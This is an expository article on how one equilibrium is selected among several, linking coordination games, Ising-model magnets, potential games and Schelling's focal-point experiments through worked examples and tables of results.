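# How one equilibrium is chosen among several: focal points, conventions, equal odds and symmetry breaking

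## The problem of several equilibria in games and in matter

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium occurs, and why, when a situation has more than one. The term belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, but physicists face the same question about magnets, growing crystals and clouds of cold atoms. In both fields, an equilibrium is a state that persists once the system is in it. A magnet can point up or down, and drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but knowing the possible equilibria is not enough to determine which will occur.

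### Two people and two gates

Ana and Ben have arranged to meet at noon at the gate of a park. Each learns on arriving that the park has a north gate and a south gate, and neither can contact the other. Both want only to meet, and the gates are equally convenient.

Game theorists describe such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player, and each player has one for every combination of actions. Here each player gets 1 if the two meet and 0 if they miss each other. Each cell of the table gives Ana's payoff first.

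| | Ben goes north | Ben goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both going north is an equilibrium, because either Ana's or Ben's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if that player alone switched to the south gate. Both going south is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because either player could gain by switching gates. Game theorists call the two matching outcomes pure equilibria, since each player picks one action for certain. This is a coordination game, meaning that the players do best by matching their choices.

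There is a third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. Suppose Ben goes north with probability p. Ana's average payoff is then p if she goes north and 1 − p if she goes south. If p is above 1/2, she does best by going north for certain, and Ben's best response is to do the same, which leads back to a pure equilibrium. Likewise, if p is below 1/2, both end up going south. Ana is willing to randomise only when p = 1/2, because both gates then give her the same average payoff. By the same reasoning, Ben is willing to randomise only if Ana goes north with probability 1/2. In the third equilibrium, called equal mixing, each therefore tosses a separate fair coin. They meet half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

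The mathematician John Nash gave the general definition of an equilibrium, and his *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may randomise. One of the paper's examples is a harsher version of the meeting game, in which each player gets 1 for a match and −10 for a miss. It has the same three equilibria, but equal mixing now yields −4.5 on average. A player who mixes equally at least gets that average whatever the other does, while a player who commits to one action risks −10. In a game Nash called solvable, players can take their parts from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium. He labelled this game "Unsolvable" because that fails here. If Ana plays her part of the north equilibrium while Ben plays his part of the south one, they end up at different gates.

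### A ball and two valleys

A physical equilibrium is a state in which the forces on an object cancel. A ball on a curved track is in equilibrium where the track is level. If the track's height at position x is x⁴ − 2x², its slope is 4x³ − 4x, which is zero at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The outer two points are the floors of two equally deep valleys. The middle one is the top of the hill between them, where a perfectly placed ball would stay until something nudged it.

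The ball also has three equilibria, two lopsided and one symmetric. The hilltop favours neither side, just as equal mixing favours neither gate. A small push is enough to upset the first, and a small shift in belief is enough to upset the second. If Ana thinks there is a 51% chance that Ben will go north, her expected payoff is 0.51 from going north and 0.49 from going south, so she does better going north than tossing a coin. Nash showed that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, meaning one that stays the same under any relabelling of the players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Swapping the names of the gates leaves Ana and Ben's payoffs unchanged, and equal mixing is the only one of their three equilibria that stays the same under the swap.

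When a system whose laws treat several states alike settles in one of them, physicists call it spontaneous symmetry breaking. In *Symmetry Breaking*, the philosophers of physics Castellani and Dardashti illustrate it with a field whose energy has the shape of the ball's track. They write that one may think of the field as "spontaneously choosing" one of the two minima because "it has no reason to prefer one over the other". The field doesn't literally choose, and the lack of a reason to prefer one side doesn't by itself make the odds equal. The odds are equal if the valleys are equal and whatever pushes the ball off the hilltop is as likely to push it left as right. A slight tilt in the track would make them unequal. Equal odds are therefore an extra assumption about the pushes and the track, which someone would have to check.

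Rezaei Lori and Grover (2026), in *Symmetry-breaking in a discrete-choice LQG mean-field game*, connect the study of equilibria in games with that in matter. They model a very large crowd of identical agents, each heading for one of two equally good destinations. Each agent tries to minimize its own effort plus a penalty for straying from the crowd's average position, and a number q sets the size of that penalty. An even split, which they call deadlock, is an equilibrium at every value of q. In their worked example, it is the only equilibrium until q reaches 13.78. Above that value, there are two more, which mirror each other. At q = 15, 76% of the crowd goes to one destination and 24% to the other in one of these equilibria, and the shares are reversed in the other.

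They assume that a share v of the crowd will end at the first destination, work out what each agent would then do, and compute the resulting share G(v). A share is an equilibrium when G(v) = v, and by symmetry v = 1/2 always is. Rezaei Lori and Grover prove that, when the penalty is strong enough, a v slightly away from 1/2 gives a G(v) further away, and that two other equilibria must therefore exist. They point out that this instability is a property of the repeated calculation, not of the crowd's movement through time. The proof therefore shows how the equilibria arise, but not which of them a given crowd would reach.

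### The selection problem

The usual argument for predicting a Nash equilibrium does not help a theorist choose among several. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting differently, so the players could not all go on believing it. This leaves a single prediction when a game has exactly one equilibrium, but when it has three, all three remain possible. Van Damme (2002), in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, asks how a rational prediction can be unique if the game has multiple equilibria.

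The physicist Serge Galam and the economist Bernard Walliser set the two fields' answers next to each other. Galam and Walliser (2010), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, compare two-player games with a simple model of a magnet, and they distinguish two gaps that both theories share. One is the implementation problem: the definition of equilibrium describes a state that lasts, and leaves out the process by which anything gets there. The other is the selection problem, which equilibrium comes about when there are several. In physics, they note, theorists often assume a random selection "with equiprobability". Game theorists have two accounts, which depend on what the players are like:

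- Players who reason their way to an equilibrium at once need shared conventions to pick the same one. An example is a focal point, an equilibrium that players expect each other to choose because something about it stands out.
- Players with limited powers of reasoning, who learn or evolve over many rounds, reach an equilibrium that depends, at least in its probabilities, on where they started and what happened on the way.

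Only the learning account applies to a magnet, because a magnet's parts hold no beliefs. Galam and Walliser mention that physicists commonly assume equal odds, but they offer no measurement to support this.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory in 1988 that picks one equilibrium in every game from the game's mathematical structure alone, without using conventions or history. As van Damme explains, the theory implies that a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. For Ana and Ben that means equal mixing, so a pair who followed the theory would miss each other half the time. When payoffs differ, they can help select an equilibrium. Dong and Zhang's *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) starts with players who spread their choices evenly and ignore payoffs, then raises the weight on payoffs step by step and follows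 the equilibrium as it moves. With two players, this method selects the option with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. If meeting at the north gate were worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and meeting at the south gate 5 and 4, the sums would be 4 and about 4.24, and the method would select the south gate even though the north gate has the larger total payoff. With equal gates the sums tie, and the theorem does not apply.

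Myerson credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the opposite approach, in which anything in a game's surroundings or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so to play it. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day and play the same game. Two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets nothing. People on one island have come to expect friendliness, and people on the other have come to expect aggression. Nobody on the aggressive island can do better by becoming friendly alone, because their payoff would drop from 20 to 0. The payoffs are the same on both islands, so something else must explain why the islands differ.

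Laboratory results fit this picture in part. Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997) analyses experiments in which groups repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In one version, each person's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort, so there were seven equilibria, one for each level that everyone could share. The groups usually converged on an equilibrium, and which one depended systematically on group size and the payoff rule. In Crawford's fitted model, several equilibria are possible before play begins. Group size and the payoff rule affect how likely each one is, and chance events in the early rounds determine which one the group locks into.

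### Three meanings of "equal probability"

People who call two equilibria "equally likely" may mean any of three things, which give different numbers for Ana and Ben.

| | Both at north gate | Both at south gate | They miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Equal-odds selection | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Uniform belief | not determined | not determined | not determined |

Under equal mixing, each player tosses a separate coin, and the pair often ends up in neither pure equilibrium. Equal-odds selection always produces one of the pure equilibria, each with the same probability. For example, a ball that rolls off the hilltop under even-handed pushes always comes to rest in one of the two valleys, each with probability 1/2. Ana and Ben can achieve this only if something links their choices. They could both watch a single coin toss and choose north on heads and south on tails,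 and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

The two patterns are easy to confuse because each player's own record looks the same in both. Ana goes north half the time either way, so an observer who watches only her can't tell which pattern is at work. An observer who watches both players can soon tell the patterns apart, because under equal mixing the chance that they meet on twenty days out of twenty is less than one in a million.

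A uniform belief is a state of mind, so if Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to be at either gate, we can't infer where Ben is or even what Ana will do. Both gates look equally good to her, and she may go north every day out of habit. Game theorists' notation makes it easy to confuse beliefs with behaviour because, as van Damme notes, a mixed strategy can be read either as deliberate randomising or as another player's estimate of what someone will do. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, takes the second reading, in which the probabilities express each player's uncertainty about the others and no player has to randomise.

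Such a belief can even make one outcome certain. In van Damme's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they differ, the one who goes for the stag gets 0 and the other gets 3. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 2.5 from hares, and so hunts hares. (The stag is the better choice only if the hunter thinks the other will go for it with a probability above 2/3.) If both hunters hold the uniform belief, both always hunt hares, even though each gives the other only a 1/2 chance of doing so.

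### Four questions for any selection

To explain why one equilibrium occurred rather than another, we need to answer four questions. The same questions apply to strangers trying to find each other in a city, a cooling magnet, crystals growing in a salt solution and two firms considering whether to enter the same small market.

- What does the selecting? It may be a name that stands out, a habit, a difference in payoffs, a stray push or a hidden tilt.
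- Is the outcome fixed or random? It is fixed if the same starting conditions always lead to the same equilibrium. "Random" often means only that the deciding push was too small for anyone to measure.
- Are the odds equal? A selection can be random and still lopsided, as with the ball on a tilted track.
- What would show it? The best evidence is many runs from the same start, and the number needed grows fast as the suspected bias shrinks. With equal odds, 100 runs will typically land within about 5 percentage points of an even split, so a count of 54 to 46 is no sign of bias. Detecting true odds of 51 to 49 takes something like 10,000 runs. Some selections happen only once, and then the evidence has to come from the record of how that one outcome came about.

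## Two players and two spins: a game written as a magnet

Ana and Ben's problem at the two gates has the same mathematical form as a very small magnet described by the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz formulated in 1920 and Ernst Ising solved in one dimension in 1925. Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, review the model's uses outside physics, in the study of opinions, markets, segregation and games. Galam and Walliser reduce the model to two spins. They admit that the physical interpretation of so small a magnet is dubious, but its size lets them compare it term by term with a game that has two players and two actions each.

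### Spins, coupling and field

A spin is a unit in a model of a magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1). The coupling J links a pair of spins: if J is positive, the energy is lower when they point the same way. The field h acts on each spin separately, and a positive h lowers the energy of a spin that points up. For two spins, s₁ and s₂, the total energy is

E = −J s₁s₂ − h s₁ − h s₂

If J is 1/2 and there is no field, the energy is −1/2 when the spins agree and +1/2 when they differ. If "up" stands for the north gate and "down" for the south gate, each player's payoff in Ana and Ben's game is 1/2 minus this energy, which comes to 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't.

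The two notions of equilibrium also match. At zero temperature, when there is no random jostling, a state of the magnet is an equilibrium if flipping either spin alone would not lower the energy. Both-up and both-down meet this condition, just as north-north and south-south meet Nash's.

### Turning payoffs into J, h and k

The gates are an easy case, because the players care only about matching. In a general symmetric game with two actions, a player gets a if both choose up, b for choosing up while the other chooses down, c for choosing down while the other chooses up, and d if both choose down. A formula with four coefficients can fit any four such numbers:

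payoff to player 1 = m + h s₁ + k s₂ + J s₁s₂

Substituting the four combinations of +1 and −1 gives four equations:

- a = m + h + k + J
- b = m + h − k − J
- c = m − h + k − J
- d = m − h − k + J

J has a plus sign in the equations for a and d and a minus sign in the other two. Adding a and d and subtracting b and c therefore cancels everything else and leaves 4J. The same trick works for the other coefficients:

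- J = (a − b − c + d)/4, the part of the payoff that depends on whether the players match.
- h = (a + b − c − d)/4, the part that depends only on the player's own action.
- k = (a − b + c − d)/4, the part that depends only on the other player's action.
- m = (a + b + c + d)/4, the average of the four payoffs.

J and h are the magnet's coupling and field. The Ising model has no k term, and Galam and Walliser add one, which they label "altruistic".

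Their paper gives two versions of these formulas. An early passage divides by 2 for J and does not divide for h, while the later passage that introduces k divides by 4 throughout. The later version is correct. Sarkar and Benjamin (2018), who build on the paper in *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*, also divide by 4.

### A stag hunt in full

Suppose Ana and Ben go hunting. If both go for the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and one who goes for hares gets 3 whatever the other does. This game is slightly simpler than van Damme's version. If choosing the stag is spin up, then a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 3, and the formulas give J = 1, h = −0.5, k = 1 and m = 2.5. The table shows how J, h, k and m combine to give each payoff.

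| Own choice, other's choice | J part | h part | k part | Average m | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Stag, hare | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Hare, stag | −1 | +0.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Hare, hare | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |

The matching magnet has energy −s₁s₂ + 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂. This is 0 when both hunters go for the stag, 1 when they differ, and −2 when both hunt hares. Stag-stag and hare-hare are both equilibria, since the energy rises if only one hunter switches. Hare-hare has the lowest energy, but both hunters would rather be at stag-stag, where they each get 4 instead of 3.

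The mismatch comes from k. If Ana switches from hare to stag, her payoff changes by 2(h + J s₂), which is +1 if Ben hunts the stag and −3 if he hunts hares. This change doesn't include k, because the k part of her payoff depends only on Ben's choice. So k affects how much she receives but not which action is better for her.

To see what this does to the energy, set k to 0 and leave everything else alone:

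| | Payoff with k = 1 | Payoff with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go for the stag | 4 | 3 |
| Stag alone | 0 | 1 |
| Hare while the other goes for the stag | 3 | 2 |
| Both hunt hares | 3 | 4 |

In both games, a hunter gains 1 by joining a stag hunter and loses 3 by going for the stag alone. J and h are the same, so the energies are too. But both hunters are better off at stag-stag when k = 1 and at hare-hare when k = 0. Any rule that picks an equilibrium from J and h alone must pick the same one in both games, so in one of them it picks the equilibrium that is worse for both hunters.

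In general, the payoff at up-up exceeds the payoff at down-down by 2(h + k), while the energy at up-up is lower by 4h. Lowest energy therefore goes with highest payoff whenever h and h + k have the same sign. That is the case in the stag hunt that Galam and Walliser use themselves, which pays 7 each for a deer caught together, −1 for hunting deer alone and 1 for rabbits. There h is +1 and k is 2, so the energy is lowest where both hunt deer. (They present this game as J = 2, h = 1 and a constant of 4, with no k. Those numbers give the right incentives, but they would pay 5 instead of 1 to two hunters who both go for rabbits.)

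### What a magnet can and cannot reproduce

Galam and Walliser went through every two-by-two game, symmetric or not, and asked whether some choice of couplings and fields has the same equilibria. They didn't need the exact payoffs, only whether up is better than, worse than or equal to down for each player, both when the other plays up and when the other plays down. That makes nine possibilities per player and 81 for a pair. Many differ only in the names of the players or actions, which leaves 15 distinct patterns, and couplings and fields can produce all of them.

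For symmetric games the conditions are short, because a player's best action depends only on the sign of h + J s₂:

- If J is larger than the size of h, there are two equilibria in which the players match, as in the stag hunt.
- If J is negative and larger in size than h, there are two equilibria in which they do the opposite of each other.
- If h is larger in size than J, there is one equilibrium, and each player has an action that is best whatever the other does.

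In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. This game has no pure equilibrium. To write it as a magnet, Galam and Walliser set the effect of spin 2 on spin 1 to +1 and the effect of spin 1 on spin 2 to −1. In most physical applications the two effects must be equal, because action equals reaction, so the correspondence between game and magnet is purely formal.

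The prisoner's dilemma is harder to fit because it needs k. In their version, each player gets 2 if both defect and 4 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0. With defection as up, J = 0, h = 1, k = −2 and m = 3. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 2 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. A magnet with h = 1 has the same single equilibrium. But without k, each player would get 4 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated, and there would be no dilemma. The same is true for any J and h that make up-up the only equilibrium, because h must then be positive, and without k each player gets 2h more at up-up than at down-down.

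The Ising model can reproduce the equilibria of any two-by-two game, but in some games it gets the comparison between outcomes wrong unless k is added. In their review, Mullick and Sen mention only that the model can reproduce the equilibria. Galam and Walliser say that k has no clear interpretation in statistical mechanics. It would be an energy that belongs to one spin but depends only on the direction of the other.

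### Games with a common energy function

A magnet has a single energy for both spins, whereas a game has a separate payoff for each player. Galam and Walliser conclude that once k is present, the separate energies of the two spins cannot come from a single function. This is true if the function has to reproduce each player's full payoff, but too strong if it only has to track what each player gains by switching. Game theorists call a game a potential game if it has a function of this second kind.

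A potential game has a single function of everybody's actions, the potential, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, credit the concept to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who also proved a simple test for it. For a two-by-two game, the test is to go round the four outcomes, with one player switching at a time, and add up what each player gains or loses by switching. The game has a potential if the total is zero.

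In the stag hunt, start with both hunters going for the stag:

1. Ana switches to hares and loses 1.
2. Ben switches to hares and gains 3.
3. Ana goes back to the stag and loses 3.
4. Ben goes back to the stag and gains 1.

The total is zero, so the game has a potential, J s₁s₂ + h s₁ + h s₂, which is the energy of the magnet with its sign reversed. Matching pennies has no potential, because the losing player gains 2 by switching at every outcome, and the four switches in a full round add up to 8.

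Szabó and Borsos show that every symmetric two-by-two game, including the prisoner's dilemma, is a potential game. If the two players' couplings differ, the total around the loop is four times the difference, so the test requires equal couplings, which is the physicist's requirement that action equal reaction. When each player has three actions, even a symmetric game can fail the test, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

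The potential leaves out part of what the players receive. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, writes each player's payoff as the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. In the stag hunt, that extra term is 4 if the other hunter goes for the stag and 1 if the other hunts hares. The potential is 0 at stag-stag and 2 at hare-hare, so each hunter's payoff is 4 at stag-stag and 3 at hare-hare. By going for the stag instead of hares, each hunter therefore gives the other 3 more, on top of any change in the potential. That benefit isn't part of either hunter's own incentives, so the potential can't include it.

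Adding the two payoffs together gives a function that does count it. In the stag hunt the total is 8 at stag-stag and 6 at hare-hare. Galam and Walliser do the same for the prisoner's dilemma and find that the sum is highest when both cooperate. But that outcome isn't an equilibrium, so a function that measures the total benefit can't also be used to predict where self-interested players will stop. The two functions agree when b = c, since both players then get the same payoff in every outcome, as Ana and Ben do at the gates.

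Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, extend this to any finite game. They split a game into a potential part, a part made of cycles like the one in matching pennies, and a "nonstrategic" part that corresponds to k and m here. Changing the nonstrategic part leaves the equilibria in place but changes how good they are for the players. They prove that a suitable change can make the equilibria coincide with the outcomes where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

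### Which equilibrium the spins reach

At zero temperature, the fact that hare-hare has the lowest energy doesn't guarantee that the hunters end up there. Mullick and Sen describe the usual rule for a magnet at zero temperature, in which a spin picked at random flips if that lowers the energy, stays as it is if flipping would raise the energy, and has an even chance of flipping if the energy would stay the same.

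Suppose the magnet for the stag hunt starts with one spin up and one down, at energy 1. Flipping the up spin leads to hare-hare, with energy −2, and flipping the down spin leads to stag-stag, with energy 0. Both flips lower the energy, so whichever spin is picked first flips, and the pair then stays where it is. The two equilibria have equal odds of 1/2, even though their energies are quite different. The odds are the same if the four possible starting states are equally likely, since a quarter of the runs start at each equilibrium and the rest split evenly.

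The result changes if the hunter with more to gain always moves first. A mismatched pair then always ends up hunting hares, because the lone stag hunter gains 3 by switching while the hare hunter gains only 1. The payoffs and energies don't determine which rule applies, so in this case the implementation problem has to be solved before the selection problem.

Energy affects the odds once there is some noise. Above zero temperature, spins sometimes turn the wrong way, and in the long run the lower-energy state is more likely, with probabilities given by the Gibbs distribution. For this reason, Szabó and Borsos call the equilibrium with the highest potential the preferred one and compare it to the ground state, a physical system's state of lowest energy. In a symmetric game with two matching equilibria, it is also the risk-dominant one, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely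 to choose either option expects to gain 2h by choosing up rather than down.

When J and h are carried over to larger groups, the field should be counted once for each game a player plays. Sarkar and Benjamin put players in an endless line, where each plays both neighbours, and add noise. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. They report that about 35% of the players cooperate when mutual defection gives each player 0.5. But their energy counts the coupling once for each neighbour and the field only once per player, even though a player gains from defecting in both games. With cooperation as up, J is −0.375 and h is −0.625. If the field counts once, a player between two defectors has lower energy when cooperating, which contradicts the payoffs. If it counts twice, defecting has lower energy whatever the neighbours do,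 which matches the payoffs. The cooperation they find at low noise seems to come from counting the field only once.

### What a spin cannot expect

A spin responds to its neighbour's actual direction, but Ana has to choose without knowing what Ben will do, so she responds to what she expects. The formula for her best action still works if we replace s₂ with the average she expects. If she thinks Ben will go for the stag with probability p, that average is 2p − 1, and going for the stag is better when h + J(2p − 1) is positive. With J = 1 and h = −0.5, this means p above 3/4. J and h determine the threshold but not p, which has no counterpart in a magnet.

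*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compares two stag hunts that people played for 75 rounds. Silva's risk figures are the same for both games and imply J = 6 and h = −0.5, so the games are identical as magnets. In the first round, however, 64% of the players chose the stag in one game and 81% in the other, and by the last round the figures were 50% and 88%. The game with more stag hunters had the larger gap between the two equilibrium payoffs. Since that gap is 2(h + k) and h is the same in both games, it also had the larger k.

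So people respond to something that changes none of their incentives. Silva suggests that the payoff gap can serve as a coordination device. A large gap may make the stag equilibrium stand out, which gives each player a reason to expect the other to choose it and so raises p. However, k itself may not be the right quantity to look at. When Silva pooled ten experiments, with 33 different games and 2,528 individual choices, the payoff gap was a statistically significant predictor of choosing the stag, but k was not. The pair of games with equal J and h can't separate the two, because k and the gap rise together in that pair.

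## Meeting a stranger in New York: focal points

In a stag hunt, a large gap between the payoffs may help each hunter guess what the other will do. Ana and Ben have no such help, because both gates have the same payoff. They can use only labels, meaning the gates' names, their positions and anything else that doesn't affect the payoffs. In the 1950s, Thomas Schelling began asking people to solve problems like this one, and they did much better than chance.

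### Schelling's questions

In his best-known question, Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. The other person had the same instructions. In a second question, he gave the date of the meeting and asked for the time, to the minute.

Schelling (1980) reports in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that an absolute majority of respondents chose to meet at the information booth at Grand Central Station and that nearly all chose noon. He gives no exact count for the station. If it was a bare majority, two respondents drawn at random would both have gone there about one time in four, which is still far better than two people could do by wandering around a city.

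Schelling called his sample unscientific and noted that the answer might reflect the fact that the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. He later told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that many of them were Yale students. The idea came from a trip across the United States with two companions, when all three thought of the main post office as the place to meet. They had given their mothers lists of cities where they would look for mail, and a traveller's mail went to the main post office. The station stood out for one group and the post office for the other because the two groups shared different experiences.

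His other questions had answers that are easier to count.

| Task | Most common answer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which everybody gets if all agree | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles, the same way as a partner | 50 and 50 | 36 of 41 |
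| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, knowing the first | The leader on the first ballot | 20 of 22 |

Schelling calls such answers focal points. Most are prominent in some way, but he thought uniqueness was equally essential. He tried out several maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. If the map had three similar houses, two people who both thought of a house would have only one chance in three of meeting.

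Extra information can also spoil a focal point. In one problem, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without communicating. Most proposed paying in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides chose an equal split.

### The coordination index

It is hard to compare these counts, because two people are more likely to match by luck when there are two options than when there are sixteen. Experimenters therefore use the coordination index, which is the probability that two different respondents, drawn at random, gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

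index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

The denominator is the number of ordered pairs of different people. Each term in the numerator's sum is the number of those pairs in which both people chose option j.

The 42 people who chose heads or tails form 42 × 41 = 1,722 ordered pairs. In 36 × 35 = 1,260 of these pairs both people said heads, and in 6 × 5 = 30 both said tails, so the index is 1,290/1,722, or about 0.75.

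The normalised index is the index multiplied by the number of options. If people choose among k options with equal probability, two of them match with probability 1/k, so the normalised index is 1 for any k. Its maximum is k. Heads or tails scores about 1.5 out of 2. In the grid of sixteen squares, the 24 people who ticked the upper left corner give an index of at least 0.34 and a normalised index of at least 5.4. Two people were less likely to match on the grid than on the coin, but their chance of matching on the grid was a much larger multiple of the chance under random choice.

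The same counts show how far heads or tails was from either kind of equal probability.

| | Both heads | Both tails | They miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal-odds selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Schelling's respondents | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A match on heads was 42 times as likely as a match on tails. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the lopsided count, because if 42 people each tossed a fair coin, 36 or more heads would come up about once in 700,000 tries.

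### Habit and coordination

We can't tell from the count whether people said heads to match a partner or because they say "heads" whenever somebody asks them to name a side of a coin. To separate the two explanations, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) gave the same questions to two groups in *The Nature of Salience*. One group of 88 people simply answered, and the other group of 90 earned more if they matched an unknown partner.

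About 76% of the first group said heads, compared with 87% of the group trying to match. Two people from the first group would have matched about 63% of the time without trying, and two from the second about 77%. So habit accounts for roughly half of the improvement over a coin toss. It probably explains a good deal of Schelling's 75% too.

Other questions gave different results. When people could write any number, the most common answer in the first group was 7, chosen by about 11%, while 40% of the group trying to match wrote 1. The most common colour was blue in the first group and red in the second. So people who want to match don't just give the answer they would have given anyway, and they don't always choose what other people like best.

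Mehta and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an option can be salient, or stand out. It may be the first to come to a person's own mind, the one that person thinks will come first to other people's minds, or the one picked out by a rule that would work well for matching if everyone followed it. "Write the smallest positive number" is a better rule than "write your favourite number" because it gives the same answer to everyone who thinks of it, whereas people have different favourites.

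### Guessing step by step or reasoning as a team

These kinds of salience lead to two competing explanations of how people find a focal point. One is level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and picks whatever is attractive. A level-1 player expects the other to be at level 0 and chooses the best reply to that. A level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

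Suppose level-0 players choose numbers as the first group did, so that 7 is the most common. A level-1 player then does best by writing 7, a level-2 player writes 7 to match the level-1 player, and so on at each higher level. This fits the choice of heads, which was the first group's favourite and the most common answer in the group trying to match. It doesn't fit the choice of the number 1, unless players were wrong about what other people would choose.

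The other explanation is team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. A player who reasons this way asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?". The player looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, then does their own part. When both players must pick the same number, "write 1" is such a rule. Schelling had also thought that logic led to the choice of 1, though he believed that players usually have to use imagination to find a clue before they can apply logic to it.

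Level-k theorists can reply that what matters is the players' beliefs about others, which the first group's answers don't reveal. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden dealt with this in experiments that they published in 2010. Around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered multiple-choice questions, with 14 questions in each city, under three instructions:

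- Pick: choose any option.
- Guess: say which option a randomly paired participant would choose.
- Coordinate: try to choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

The answers under "coordinate" should look much like those under "guess" if people coordinate by predicting what others would pick, but they can differ if people reason as a team. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the normalised indices and uses the two experiments as a human benchmark.

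| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Nottingham, people converged almost as well when guessing as when coordinating. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Answers were scattered when people were told to pick, but they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when told to guess or to coordinate. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts this pattern.

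In Amsterdam, answers under "guess" were hardly more concentrated than under "pick", yet people trying to coordinate did much better. They can't have relied mainly on predicting what others would pick, because guesses varied so much. Aharon and colleagues sorted the options by what made them distinctive and found that under "pick" and "guess" people leaned towards extremes, such as the largest or smallest item. Under "coordinate" they moved towards the only option that lacked a property the others shared. Bardsley and colleagues took the Amsterdam results as strong support for team reasoning and the Nottingham results as support for cognitive hierarchy theory, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

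### Whether salience is a reason to act

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that salience alone gives a rational player no reason to choose an option, even if people do choose salient ones. Suppose the north gate stands out. Ana should go there if she expects Ben to, and Ben will go there if he expects Ana to, but the same is true of the south gate. Neither can infer what the other will do just from the north gate being more noticeable.

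David Gauthier, another philosopher, had proposed a way round this in the 1970s, which was to redescribe the choice. Instead of choosing between north and south, each player chooses whether to go for the salient gate or to ignore salience and pick at random. The chance that they meet is then:

| | Ben goes for the salient gate | Ben ignores salience |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes for the salient gate | 1 | 1/2 |
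| Ana ignores salience | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Going for the salient gate is never worse than the other policy in the table, and it is better if there is any chance that the other player does it too. But the table leaves out a third policy, avoiding the salient gate. Two players who both avoid it also meet for certain, because there is only one other gate. Adding this policy means there are again two equally good ways to match, so Gilbert's objection returns.

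The objection is weaker when there are more options. If one of five gates stands out, two players who both avoid it and pick among the other four with equal odds meet only a quarter of the time. "Go for the salient one" is then the better rule for the pair, which gives a team reasoner a reason to follow it. Someone deciding as an individual may still ask why they should expect the other player to reason as a team.

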